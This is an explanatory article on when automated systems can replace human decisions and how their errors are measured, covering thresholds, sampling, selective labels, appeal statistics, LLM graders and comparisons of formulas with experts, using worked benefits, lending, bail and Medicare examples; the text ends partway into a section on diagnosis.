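# When AI may replace human decision-making, and how the errors of automated decisions are measured and reduced

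## What happens when a machine takes over a decision?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide individual cases, such as whether a bank grants a loan, an applicant gets an interview, or a claimant receives a benefit. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, counts both systems that apply fixed rules and systems that learn from data. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* range in stakes from a restaurant recommendation, through a refusal of bail, to an attack on a military target.

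Strictly, an automated decision is one that a machine makes without a person considering the individual case. The person the decision is about is called the decision subject. But people say "the computer decided" about several different arrangements, and to tell them apart we first need to identify the parts of a decision.

### The parts of a decision

Suppose a benefits office wants to stop payments on fraudulent claims. For each claim, it has to gather the facts and use them to predict how likely fraud is. It also needs a threshold, the probability above which it acts. Setting the threshold requires a value judgement about how bad it is to accuse an honest claimant compared with paying a dishonest one. A person or a machine then stops the payment, and if the claimant turns out to be honest, somebody has to take responsibility for the mistake.

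Researchers on automation have long divided work in a similar way. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) listed four functions that a designer can automate, each to a different extent: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Their list leaves out responsibility for the outcome and does not separate the value judgement from selecting a decision. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), treats that judgement as a separate task, which is to work out what each action would be worth in each situation that might arise. If a model predicts a 30% chance of fraud, for example, someone must still judge whether that is high enough to act on.

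A machine can do much of the work of making a decision. It can collect records far faster than a clerk, but only the information its form has room for. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes how one American state assessed sick people for a state-provided carer. In the field for foot problems, an assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee.

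Machine learning is best suited to prediction, but automated systems can also act. Khurana (2020), summarising earlier work by the same three economists, held that AI could not directly automate judgement or action, which is no longer true of action. Ordinary software was already acting before then. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax-office data, and the discrepancies often led to debt notices without adequate human oversight, according to the EDPS. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) sets out controls for AI agents that retrieve, infer and act continuously. It separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and treats permission to draw an inference as separate from permission to act on it.

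The value judgement is harder to hand over to a machine. A machine can apply one that somebody has written into it, and an office could even ask a language model to propose one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which people valued ethical advice from an AI about as highly as advice from humans. But the office would still have chosen to adopt the answer, and a claimant could still ask why. People and organisations remain wholly responsible for the result. Software tends to obscure which of them are responsible because, as the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* observes, the decision can seem to come from no one.

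Before any of these steps, an office must also decide whether to give the machine the case at all. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, complained that debates about automation had narrowed to whether machines or people predict better. An office can let the system settle the easy claims and pass the rest to a person, an arrangement known as deferral. To divide the claims well, it needs to know how often the machine and the person each make mistakes on each type of claim, not just on average across all claims.

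The machine's rule has to come from somewhere, and the value judgement comes in with it. The textbook chapter distinguishes three ways of getting a rule:

- Programmers translate an existing written policy into code. The policy's makers have then struck the balance between harshness and leniency, except where the policy is vague and the programmers fill the gap themselves.
- A system learns to reproduce judgements that people made in the past, as essay-grading software does. Whatever balance those people struck, the system copies it, though perhaps nobody ever wrote it down.
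- A computer searches past records for patterns that predict an outcome, such as missed loan repayments, and someone builds the rule on the prediction. That someone has to pick the outcome and the threshold.

### Advice, approval and supervision

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a scale of how a person and a computer can divide work. PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, reproduces a revised version with eight steps. Near the bottom, the computer suggests options. In the middle, it chooses an action and performs it if a person approves. One step higher, it performs the action unless a person disapproves. At the top, it does everything autonomously.

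Four arrangements on this scale matter most for decisions about people. With advice, the machine recommends a decision and a person decides. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system run and can step in. Under full automation, no person approves decisions or steps in. The difference between approval and veto matters when, for example, a system decides to stop a claimant's payments and an overworked officer does nothing. The payments continue if the system needs the officer's approval, but stop if the officer only has a veto.

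People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) extends "on the loop" to cover human intervention during the system's design. It adds a "human in command", who can decide whether and when to use the system. It also describes a human in every decision cycle as "in many cases neither possible nor desirable".

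The labels also describe where a person stands in the process, but not how much the person can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to analyse how much a person can affect a program's output. It models the person as a source of answers that the program consults. Its example is a route planner. If the planner shows one route to accept or reject, the driver can only halt it (trivial monitoring). If it shows several routes, the driver's choice fixes the result (endpoint action). If driver and planner go back and forth over when to leave, where to stop and which roads to avoid, the driver shapes the result throughout (involved interaction). A benefits officer whose screen offers only "confirm" and "cancel" is in the loop by the usual definition, but is doing trivial monitoring.

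*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the idea of the loop is no longer useful for military AI now that systems have grown complex. That may well be right for a network of weapons and sensors. But a benefit claim involves only one case and one output, so the loop is still a useful way to say who must do what before the decision takes effect.

It is less useful for advice that people nearly always follow. Suppose officers accept 99 out of 100 recommendations. Anyone who knows the recommendation can then predict the outcome almost every time. Changing the machine's threshold would change what happens to thousands of claimants, while replacing one officer with another who works the same way would change almost nothing. A person formally makes each decision, but the machine settles the cases. The EDPS notes that some authors call this "quasi-automation", and recommends that organisations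 whose staff rely heavily on recommendations treat the system as if it ran on its own. It does not class every recommendation system as an automated decision-maker, and the legal definition of an automated decision is a separate matter.

People who have the authority to overrule a tool may still follow it, for different reasons. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. The concern was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In Poland, the problem had more to do with the organisation. From 2014 to 2019, the public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support.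 Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

### Counting the errors

A hypothetical benefits office receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Its system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
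| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

The 4,900 honest claims that the system flagged are false positives, and the 200 frauds it missed are false negatives. The base rate is the share of all cases that the system should flag, here 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly, here 1,800 out of 6,700, or 27%.

So a system that catches nine frauds in ten and wrongly flags one honest claim in twenty is wrong about nearly three of every four people it flags. This is because the base rate of fraud is low. There are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so 5% of the honest claims outnumber 90% of the fraudulent ones. If 20% of claims were fraudulent and the system had the same error rates, it would flag 18,000 frauds and 4,000 honest claims, and its precision would rise to 82%. Precision therefore depends on the population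 as well as the system, and a vendor's figure from one office may not hold in the next.

Accuracy, the share of all cases decided correctly, is misleading here. The system classifies 1,800 frauds and 93,100 honest claims correctly, an accuracy of 94.9%. A system that flagged no claims would miss every fraud but score 98%, because it would get every honest claim right.

A system's precision also helps in interpreting how often staff follow its recommendations. Suppose an officer must approve each of the 6,700 flags and rejects only 67, an approval rate of 99%. Even if every rejection spared an honest claimant, 4,833 honest people would still lose their payment. A careful reviewer would reject about 73% of these flags, so a 99% approval rate is strong evidence that nobody is weighing the cases. If the system's precision were 99%, a careful reviewer would also approve 99% of the flags, and the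 approval rate could not show whether anyone was weighing the cases.

All of this assumes that someone knows which claims are really fraudulent. The example gives this information, but in a working office, finding it out is a large part of the difficulty.

### Where to put the threshold

Most systems of this kind estimate a probability for each case and flag the case if that probability is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The best threshold can be found with a little algebra.

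Write *p* for the estimated probability that a claim is fraudulent, *C_FP* for the cost of a false positive and *C_FN* for the cost of a false negative. If the office acts, it does harm only when the claim is honest, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *C_FP*. If it leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is *p* × *C_FN*. Acting is better when

(1 − *p*) × *C_FP* < *p* × *C_FN*,

and collecting the terms in *p* gives the rule: act when

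*p* > *C_FP* / (*C_FP* + *C_FN*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same rule for courts. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a conviction requires a 0.9 probability of guilt. When the two errors are equally bad, as in many civil disputes, the threshold is 0.5.

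The harm from these errors depends heavily on what happens after the system raises a flag. Suppose a missed fraud counts as one unit of harm. If a flag stops the payment and a wrongly stopped payment counts as ten units, the example system's errors add up to 49,000 + 200 = 49,200 units, compared with 2,000 if nobody is flagged. If a flag only leads to a polite phone call, and an unnecessary call counts as a twentieth of a unit, the same errors add up to 445 units and the system is well worth having. The threshold for making a call is then about 0.05.

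Costs can also differ from case to case. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. In his example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should then refuse a $20 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 34%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. Calculating these thresholds takes a slightly fuller version of the rule, because correct decisions also have costs and benefits. Each *C* becomes the difference in cost between getting that kind of case wrong and getting it right.

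The threshold differs from the ratio of errors that results, though the two are easily confused. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer, and many readers take this to require 91% certainty. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) argues that such a threshold will not necessarily produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. That ratio also depends on how accurate the decision-makers are and how many defendants are guilty. If the benefits office's records are so thin that no claim scores above 0.8, a threshold of 0.91 results in 2,000 missed frauds and no false accusations.

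People have to judge the cost ratio, because data cannot supply it. Records can show how much money fraud takes from the budget, or how many weeks an honest family goes without income after a wrong flag, but not how many lost pounds are as bad as one such week. People who agree on every figure may still disagree about that. An office that leaves the ratio unstated still makes this judgement. Standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy, which, as Elkan notes, amounts to a threshold of 0.5. An office that installs such a system without discussing the ratio therefore treats wrongly stopping an honest claimant's payment as exactly as bad as missing one fraud.

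## How is the error rate of an automated decision measured?

To count errors, an office has to compare its decisions with the answers it treats as correct, called the ground truth. These answers usually come from later outcomes, fresh decisions by experts, legal rules or appeals, all of which can mislead.

### Where the right answers come from

The recorded outcome of a decision is often a stand-in for the one that matters, even though later outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays, seem the most objective measure. American courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will offend before trial, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) counts a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. Police arrest some innocent people and never catch some offenders, so a score could predict arrests perfectly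 and still be wrong about crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) urges analysts to consider how closely the outcomes they have approximate the ones they want. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a bank makes default more likely by charging a risky borrower a higher interest rate.

Experts can re-decide a case without waiting for an outcome. The HHS Office of Inspector General, a watchdog inside the US health department, audited Medicare Advantage this way in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the coverage of Medicare, the American public health insurance mainly for older people. Coding specialists and physicians re-decided requests that insurers had refused, using records the insurers sent. The office acknowledges that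 the results depend on the reviewers' interpretations and clinical judgement.

The wording of the question also affects the labels. *Judging facts, judging norms* reports that people label cases differently when asked for facts than when asked whether someone broke a rule. For example, an expert might agree that a claimant left income off a form, but not that the claimant broke the reporting rule, because the sum was trivial.

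A clear legal rule avoids some of this. If a benefit starts at 67, a birth certificate shows whether someone is old enough. But many rules are vague. In one case from the Medicare audit, an insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not had an x-ray first. Medicare has no general requirement for other tests before a CT scan, and its manual forbids insurers to use criteria "more restrictive" than its own. But Medicare officials told the inspectors that insurers could add criteria if they were evidence-based and did not contradict Medicare's rules. The inspectors' physicians judged the scan medically necessary, but the inspectors could not determine whether the refusal was allowed.

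An auditor can compare an automated decision with the result of its appeal without arranging a separate review. But appeals cover only the decisions that people contest, and a claimant whom the office has wrongly paid is unlikely to contest the payment.

Disagreement between experts limits how small an error rate anyone can measure. Suppose two experts re-decide the same files and disagree on 10% of them. If the decision is yes or no, one of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so their own error rates average at least 5%. Now suppose an expert who is wrong on 5% of files, independently of the machine, checks the machine's decisions. A perfect machine will appear to be wrong 5% of the time. A machine with a true error rate of *e* will appear to have an error rate of

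0.95 × *e* + 0.05 × (1 − *e*).

This comes to 5.9% if *e* is 1%, and 6.8% if *e* is 2%. The second machine makes twice as many mistakes as the first, but the auditor can hardly tell them apart. If the expert and the machine tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because the machine learned from similar experts, the machine will look more accurate than it is.

A panel reduces individual reviewers' mistakes, but only in the cases it reviews. The inspector general convened a panel of three physicians only when the first reviewer found a refused service medically necessary or wanted to consult colleagues. If the first reviewer wrongly but confidently agreed with the insurer, no panel checked the case, so the audit may have missed some wrong refusals.

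### Drawing a sample

Auditors can rarely re-decide every case, so they draw some at random. Suppose they check 300 decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01.

If auditors check a random sample of 300 decisions and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of decisions checked gives a good approximation of this upper limit. An office that decided 100,000 claims could still have made almost 1,000 errors even if auditors found none in a sample of 300.

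Missed frauds are much harder to measure than false flags. In the benefits example, 4,900 of the 6,700 flagged claims were honest. If the office investigates a random sample of 500 flagged claims, it should find about 366 honest ones and can estimate the share of false flags to within about 4 percentage points. The 93,300 cleared claims include only 200 frauds, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one on average and has a one-in-three chance of containing none. Even if the office finds exactly one, the 95% interval for the total number of missed frauds is about 5 to about 1,000, so the system could be catching fewer than two thirds of frauds or nearly all of them. To estimate the number of missed frauds to within 50%, the office would have to investigate about 7,000 cleared claims.

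Taking 500 claims from each group is stratified sampling. The auditor divides the cases into groups, samples each group at random, and weights each result by the group's share of all cases. Without the weights, the estimated error rate would be about 37%, or 367 errors in the 1,000 investigated claims, because flagged claims make up half the sample but only 6.7% of all claims. With the weights, the estimate is 0.067 × 73.1% + 0.933 × 0.21%, or about 5.1%, which is the system's true error rate. An auditor can also sample more cases where errors are likely, such as claims that scored just below the threshold, as long as every claim has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

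The Medicare audit shows why stratifying helps. In one week of June 2019, the 15 insurers it covered refused 12,273 requests to approve treatment and 160,378 requests for payment. A simple random sample would have contained few treatment refusals. The inspectors instead drew 250 refusals of each kind, and also stratified by insurer size.

### When one decision hides the answer

Random sampling works when auditors can find the right answer for any case they draw. A lender cannot find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, because it sees repayment only on the loans it granted. This is called the selective labels problem, where the right answer becomes known only for cases decided one way.

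Suppose loan officers receive 1,000 applications and grant 600, and 30 of the borrowers default, a default rate of 5%. The lender then tests a new scoring system on these records. The system would have refused 50 of the 600 borrowers, including 10 who defaulted, and granted loans to 100 applicants the officers refused. Its 650 loans therefore include 20 known defaults and 100 loans with unknown outcomes. Its default rate would be 3.1% if all 100 had repaid and 18.5% if none had, so the lender cannot tell from these records whether the system is better or worse than the officers.

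In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes working as a consultant on small loans. The cases where the AI was stricter than the loan officers were easy to evaluate, but those where it was more lenient were not.

Testing a system only on accepted applicants, without the refused ones, tends to overestimate its performance. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that the accepted applicants are those an earlier score rated least risky. This could also affect legal compliance. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that an assessment based only on observed outcomes may get a system's accuracy wrong.

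The most direct remedy is to approve a few of the refused applicants at random. If the lender grants loans to 100 of them and 30 default, it can estimate the default rate among refused applicants at about 30%, give or take 9 percentage points. Using an unusual set of real data that included randomly approved loans, Kozodoi and colleagues found that guessing the outcomes of refused applicants did little to improve the scores. Using prior knowledge about those applicants to evaluate a score was more useful, and their results suggest that a lender could raise profit by about 8% by using this evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept. A lender will lose money on some randomly approved loans and can budget for that, but a court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random to test a score.

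Another remedy compares lenient and strict decision-makers. Suppose a strict loan officer and a lenient one each receive 1,000 similar applications, assigned more or less at random. The strict officer grants 600 loans, of which 30 default, and the lenient one grants 800, of which 70 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would approve, the extra 200 loans account for the extra 40 defaults, a default rate of 20%. Without running an experiment, the lender has learned about some of the people the strict officer would refuse, but it still doesn't know whether the 200 applicants the lenient officer refused would have repaid. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how a well-known study of bail used differences in leniency between judges in this way.

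The calculation fails if the officers differ in skill as well as leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example in which judges decide whether people were negligent. One judge holds 95% of the negligent people and 5% of the careful ones liable, which is 59% of people overall. Another holds 55% of the negligent people and 45% of the careful ones liable, which is 51% overall. The first judge finds more people liable but is far more lenient towards careful people. A researcher who assumes that the first judge is stricter with everyone will draw the wrong conclusions about the cases on which the two differ.

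If neither remedy is available, an analyst can still calculate bounds. Rambachan and colleagues did this with loan applications to a large Australian bank. They built a credit score and measured the probability that it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, which would be 0.5 for a coin toss. The probability was 0.637 if applicants who received no loan would have defaulted as often as similar applicants who received one. If they might have defaulted up to 1.5 times as often, it could be anywhere from 0.575, which is not much better than a coin toss, to 0.705.

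A randomised trial can measure the difference between two ways of deciding more exactly. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues for a trial in which some officers decide with AI advice and others without it. Suppose each group receives 1,000 similar applications, and 600 of the assisted officers' borrowers repay, compared with 570 of the unassisted officers'. Nobody knows how many applicants would have repaid if given a loan, but random assignment makes this number about the same in both groups. The assisted officers must therefore have wrongly refused about 30 fewer people, although the total number of wrong refusals in each group remains unknown. This method does not work for an AI whose recommendations are not carried out, because no one observes what happens to the people whom only the AI would have approved. For such a system, the trial still gives bounds, which are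 narrower than those from either group of officers alone.

### Why successful appeals are not an error rate

Critics of automated decisions often cite the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims, 12% of the claimants appeal, and 82% of the appeals succeed. If an appeal always gives the right answer, about 98 refusals were wrong and 22 were right. Nobody has checked the other 880. At one extreme they were all right, and 10% of the refusals were wrong. At the other they were all wrong, and the figure is 98%. In general, if a share *a* of refusals go to appeal and a share *s* of the appeals succeed, the share of wrong refusals lies between

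*a* × *s* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *s*).

Medicare Advantage comes close to these numbers. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, covers requests for prior authorisation, the approval an insurer must give before a patient receives a treatment. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals at least partly succeeded. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports the inspector general's figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The last column of the table applies the formula above.

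| Care requested | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

Nearly all appeals succeeded for nursing facilities, compared with about a third for long-term hospitals. The possible error rates nevertheless overlap almost entirely.

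Even these bounds assume that a successful appeal proves the refusal wrong. KFF notes that an appeal may succeed because the doctor supplied a document missing from the original request. An insurer that expects few appeals may also prefer to grant them, because a rejected appeal goes to an independent reviewer and, according to KFF, losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating.

The figures for 2025 are less informative because the new rules do not require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate bounds from them. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that 67% of appeals against non-urgent refusals succeeded at the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers. This does not show a fall from 80.7%, since the two figures cover different insurers and types of request.

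A random sample of decisions is a far better guide to the error rate than the share of appeals that succeed. In the inspector general's audit, an estimated 13% of refused treatment requests met Medicare's coverage rules. An earlier report by the same office found that about 75% of appeals succeeded between 2014 and 2016. The years differ, but using the appeal figure as an error rate would probably have overstated it by a factor of five or six. Appeals also left most of the wrong refusals in place. Within three months, insurers had reversed wrong refusals amounting to only 3% of all refusals, or roughly a quarter of the wrong ones.

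### Using an AI to grade decisions

Expert reviews are expensive, and a language model can read thousands of files in the time a person takes to read one. Developers already use language models to grade other models' answers, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. An auditor could also use one to grade an office's decisions, but would have to account for the grader's own errors.

Some of these errors are systematic. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a test of a grader whose instructions included sample answers marked as acceptable or not. When most of the samples were acceptable, the grader approved far more answers than people did, raising the measured accuracy by up to 26.8 percentage points. Samples skewed equally towards rejection had no such effect. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) discusses graders' overconfidence in answers from their own model family and proposes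 a way to recalibrate the graders. An office that uses related models to decide claims and to grade those decisions risks undercounting its errors.

Prediction-powered inference corrects for such biases without requiring anyone to identify them. The AI grades all the cases, experts grade a random sample of them, and the average difference between the experts' grades and the AI's corrects the AI's total. Let *Ŷ* be 1 if the AI marks a decision as wrong and 0 otherwise, and let *Y* be the expert's grade on the same scale. If the AI alone grades *n* decisions, and both the AI and the experts grade another *m*, the estimated error rate is

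*θ̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *Ŷᵢ* + (1/*m*) Σ (*Yⱼ* − *Ŷⱼ*),

where the first sum runs over the *n* decisions and the second over the *m*. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this estimate is unbiased for samples of any size. That holds however poor the grader is, provided the experts' sample is random and their grades are right.

Suppose the AI marks 8% of 20,000 decisions as wrong. On another 500 decisions, which experts also check, the AI marks 40 as wrong and the experts mark 60. The experts' error rate is 20/500, or 4 percentage points, higher than the AI's, so adding 4 points to the original 8% gives a corrected error rate of 12%.

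The AI's usefulness depends on how often it agrees with the experts about individual cases. If they disagree on 30 of the 500, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the experts' grades alone. The office would need about 880 expert grades to get the same margin without the AI. But if none of the 40 cases the AI marks as errors are among the 60 the experts mark, the margin grows to 3.9 points, which is worse than using the experts' grades alone.

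A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the AI only as much weight as it deserves:

*θ̂* = (1/*m*) Σ *Yⱼ* + *λ* × [(1/*n*) Σ *Ŷᵢ* − (1/*m*) Σ *Ŷⱼ*].

This is the original formula when *λ* = 1, and it uses only the experts' grades when *λ* = 0. The analyst chooses the *λ* that gives the smallest margin of error.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an older correction, named after Rogan and Gladen. It uses the grader's sensitivity, *q₁*, which is the share of true positives that it recognises, and its specificity, *q₀*, the share of true negatives that it recognises. If the grader marks a share *p̂* of all cases as positive, the corrected share is

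*θ̂* = (*p̂* + *q₀* − 1) / (*q₀* + *q₁* − 1).

The denominator in the Rogan-Gladen correction is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses, so a weak grader makes the estimate unstable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI graders mark two language models' answers to biology questions. For one grader, the denominator was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any mistake in the numerator about elevenfold. Applying a calibration from one model's answers to both models could lead to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference gives a smaller margin of error than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

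### Before launch and after it

An office can test a system before launch by shadow running it, which means the system processes live cases but its decisions have no effect and staff decide as before. This shows what the system would have decided in each case, but not what would have happened to people whom the staff refused and the system would have approved, which is the selective labels problem. It also does not show how staff would behave if they saw the system's advice. As D'Amour points out, nobody can observe how an officer who decided a case with AI help would have decided the same case without it.

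Shadow running lets an office compare a system with its staff by having experts review relatively few claims. If the system and the staff reach the same yes-or-no decision, they are either both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect the difference between their error rates. Suppose they disagree on 4,000 of 100,000 claims, and experts re-decide a random 400 of these and side with the system in 240. The system was then right in about 2,400 of the disagreements and wrong in about 1,600, so it made about 800 fewer errors than the staff. To estimate how many errors the two have in common, the office also needs experts to re-decide a random sample of the claims on which the system and staff agreed.

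After launch, the error rate can drift as the cases or the software change. If fraud in the benefits example fell from 2% of claims to 1% and the system still caught 90% of frauds and flagged 5% of honest claims, its precision would fall from 27% to 15%. The share of claims flagged would fall only from 6.7% to 5.9%, so a manager watching that figure might miss the problem. A monthly check of 100 randomly chosen flagged claims would typically reveal it, by finding about 15 frauds instead of 27. An AI grader also needs to be checked against new expert grades, because a correction based on last year's cases may not fit this year's.

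Software faults can also go unnoticed. During the Medicare audit, an insurer discovered a fault in its system only after the inspectors asked for the file on a refused payment of $108. The system had failed to send certain claims to staff for checking. It had also picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapist, who then appeared to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer told the inspectors that the fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

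## Do machines make fewer errors than the people they replace?

A system's error rate helps an office decide whether to use it only if the office also knows the error rate of the alternative. A system that wrongly refuses 5% of claims is better than staff who wrongly refuse 8%, but worse than staff who wrongly refuse 2%. Psychologists began comparing human judgment with simple formulas and tables before computers were common.

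### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as whether a student would do well or a parolee would reoffend. Each study compared an expert's judgment with the result of a formula. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) compared the accuracy of experts and formulas across 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly better in 63 studies, the expert was clearly better in 8, and the other 65 were roughly ties. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The gap did not close when the experts were more experienced, and it widened when the information included an interview. In the ties, which made up almost half the studies, accuracy gave no strong reason to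 choose either method, and the formula's main advantage was that it was cheaper.

Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even a simple formula that gave every factor the same weight could often beat experts. Experts usually know which facts matter, but they are bad at combining them consistently. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the judgements of individual clinical psychologists and found that the formulas generally diagnosed patients more accurately than the psychologists they imitated. So a system that learns from past human decisions can make fewer errors than the people who made those decisions, although it will also learn their consistent mistakes.

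Dressel and Farid (2018) gave people recruited online short descriptions of American defendants and asked who would reoffend. They did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts use, and both were right roughly two times in three. Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and got the same result, but the algorithms did better than people who weren't told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges deciding on bail don't get such immediate feedback either, so the original experiment probably overstated how well people predict reoffending in practice.

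### Noise

Noise is inconsistency between people who decide the same case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) describes how an insurance company measured it by asking its underwriters, who set premiums, to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by 10% or 15%, but the median difference was 55% of the pair's average, as when one underwriter quotes $7,250 and another $12,750.

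Noise is different from bias, which is the average error across everyone who might have handled the case. If errors are squared before averaging, the two add up neatly:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose the right premium for a case is $10,000. The underwriters average $11,000, with a standard deviation of $3,000, so their mean squared error is 1,000² + 3,000², or 10 million. A formula that always quotes $12,000 has twice the bias but no noise, and its mean squared error is only 4 million. If it always quoted $14,000, the figure would be 16 million and the company should keep its underwriters. Consistency reduces error only as long as the formula is not too far off.

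A fixed formula has no noise because the same inputs always produce the same output. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so an office that uses one should measure the model's noise as it would measure noise among staff, by submitting identical cases several times.

### The New York bail study

The best-known modern comparison involves judges in New York City, who decide whether a defendant goes home or to jail before trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on records of arrests between 2008 and 2013 and tested it on cases left out of the training data. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so a missed court date counted as the bad outcome.

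In a simulation reported in "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions", an algorithm that jailed as many defendants as the judges did would have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the algorithm could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates. Much of the gain came from defendants at the extremes of predicted risk. Judges released about half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court.

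Because of the selective labels problem, the headline figures depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. As a check, the researchers used differences in leniency between judges. They had the algorithm jail the riskiest of the defendants lenient judges had released, until it was as strict as the stricter judges, and it still did better than those judges.

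A harder objection is that the judges may have had other aims. A judge who releases a risky defendant because she is the only carer for two children may not have misjudged the risk. Ashesh Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, tested whether differing values or private information could explain the New York decisions. They could not explain the decisions of at least 20% of judges, which means these judges made systematic mistakes about risk. The other judges may also have made mistakes, but their decisions were consistent with reasonable preferences, so the share of judges' decisions that were errors is not well established. The algorithm's advantage in predicting missed court dates is fairly well established, but it never decided a real case.

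### Diagnosis

A bail algorithm receives a finished file, but a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Older formulas were of little help with these decisions. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that makes them, and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

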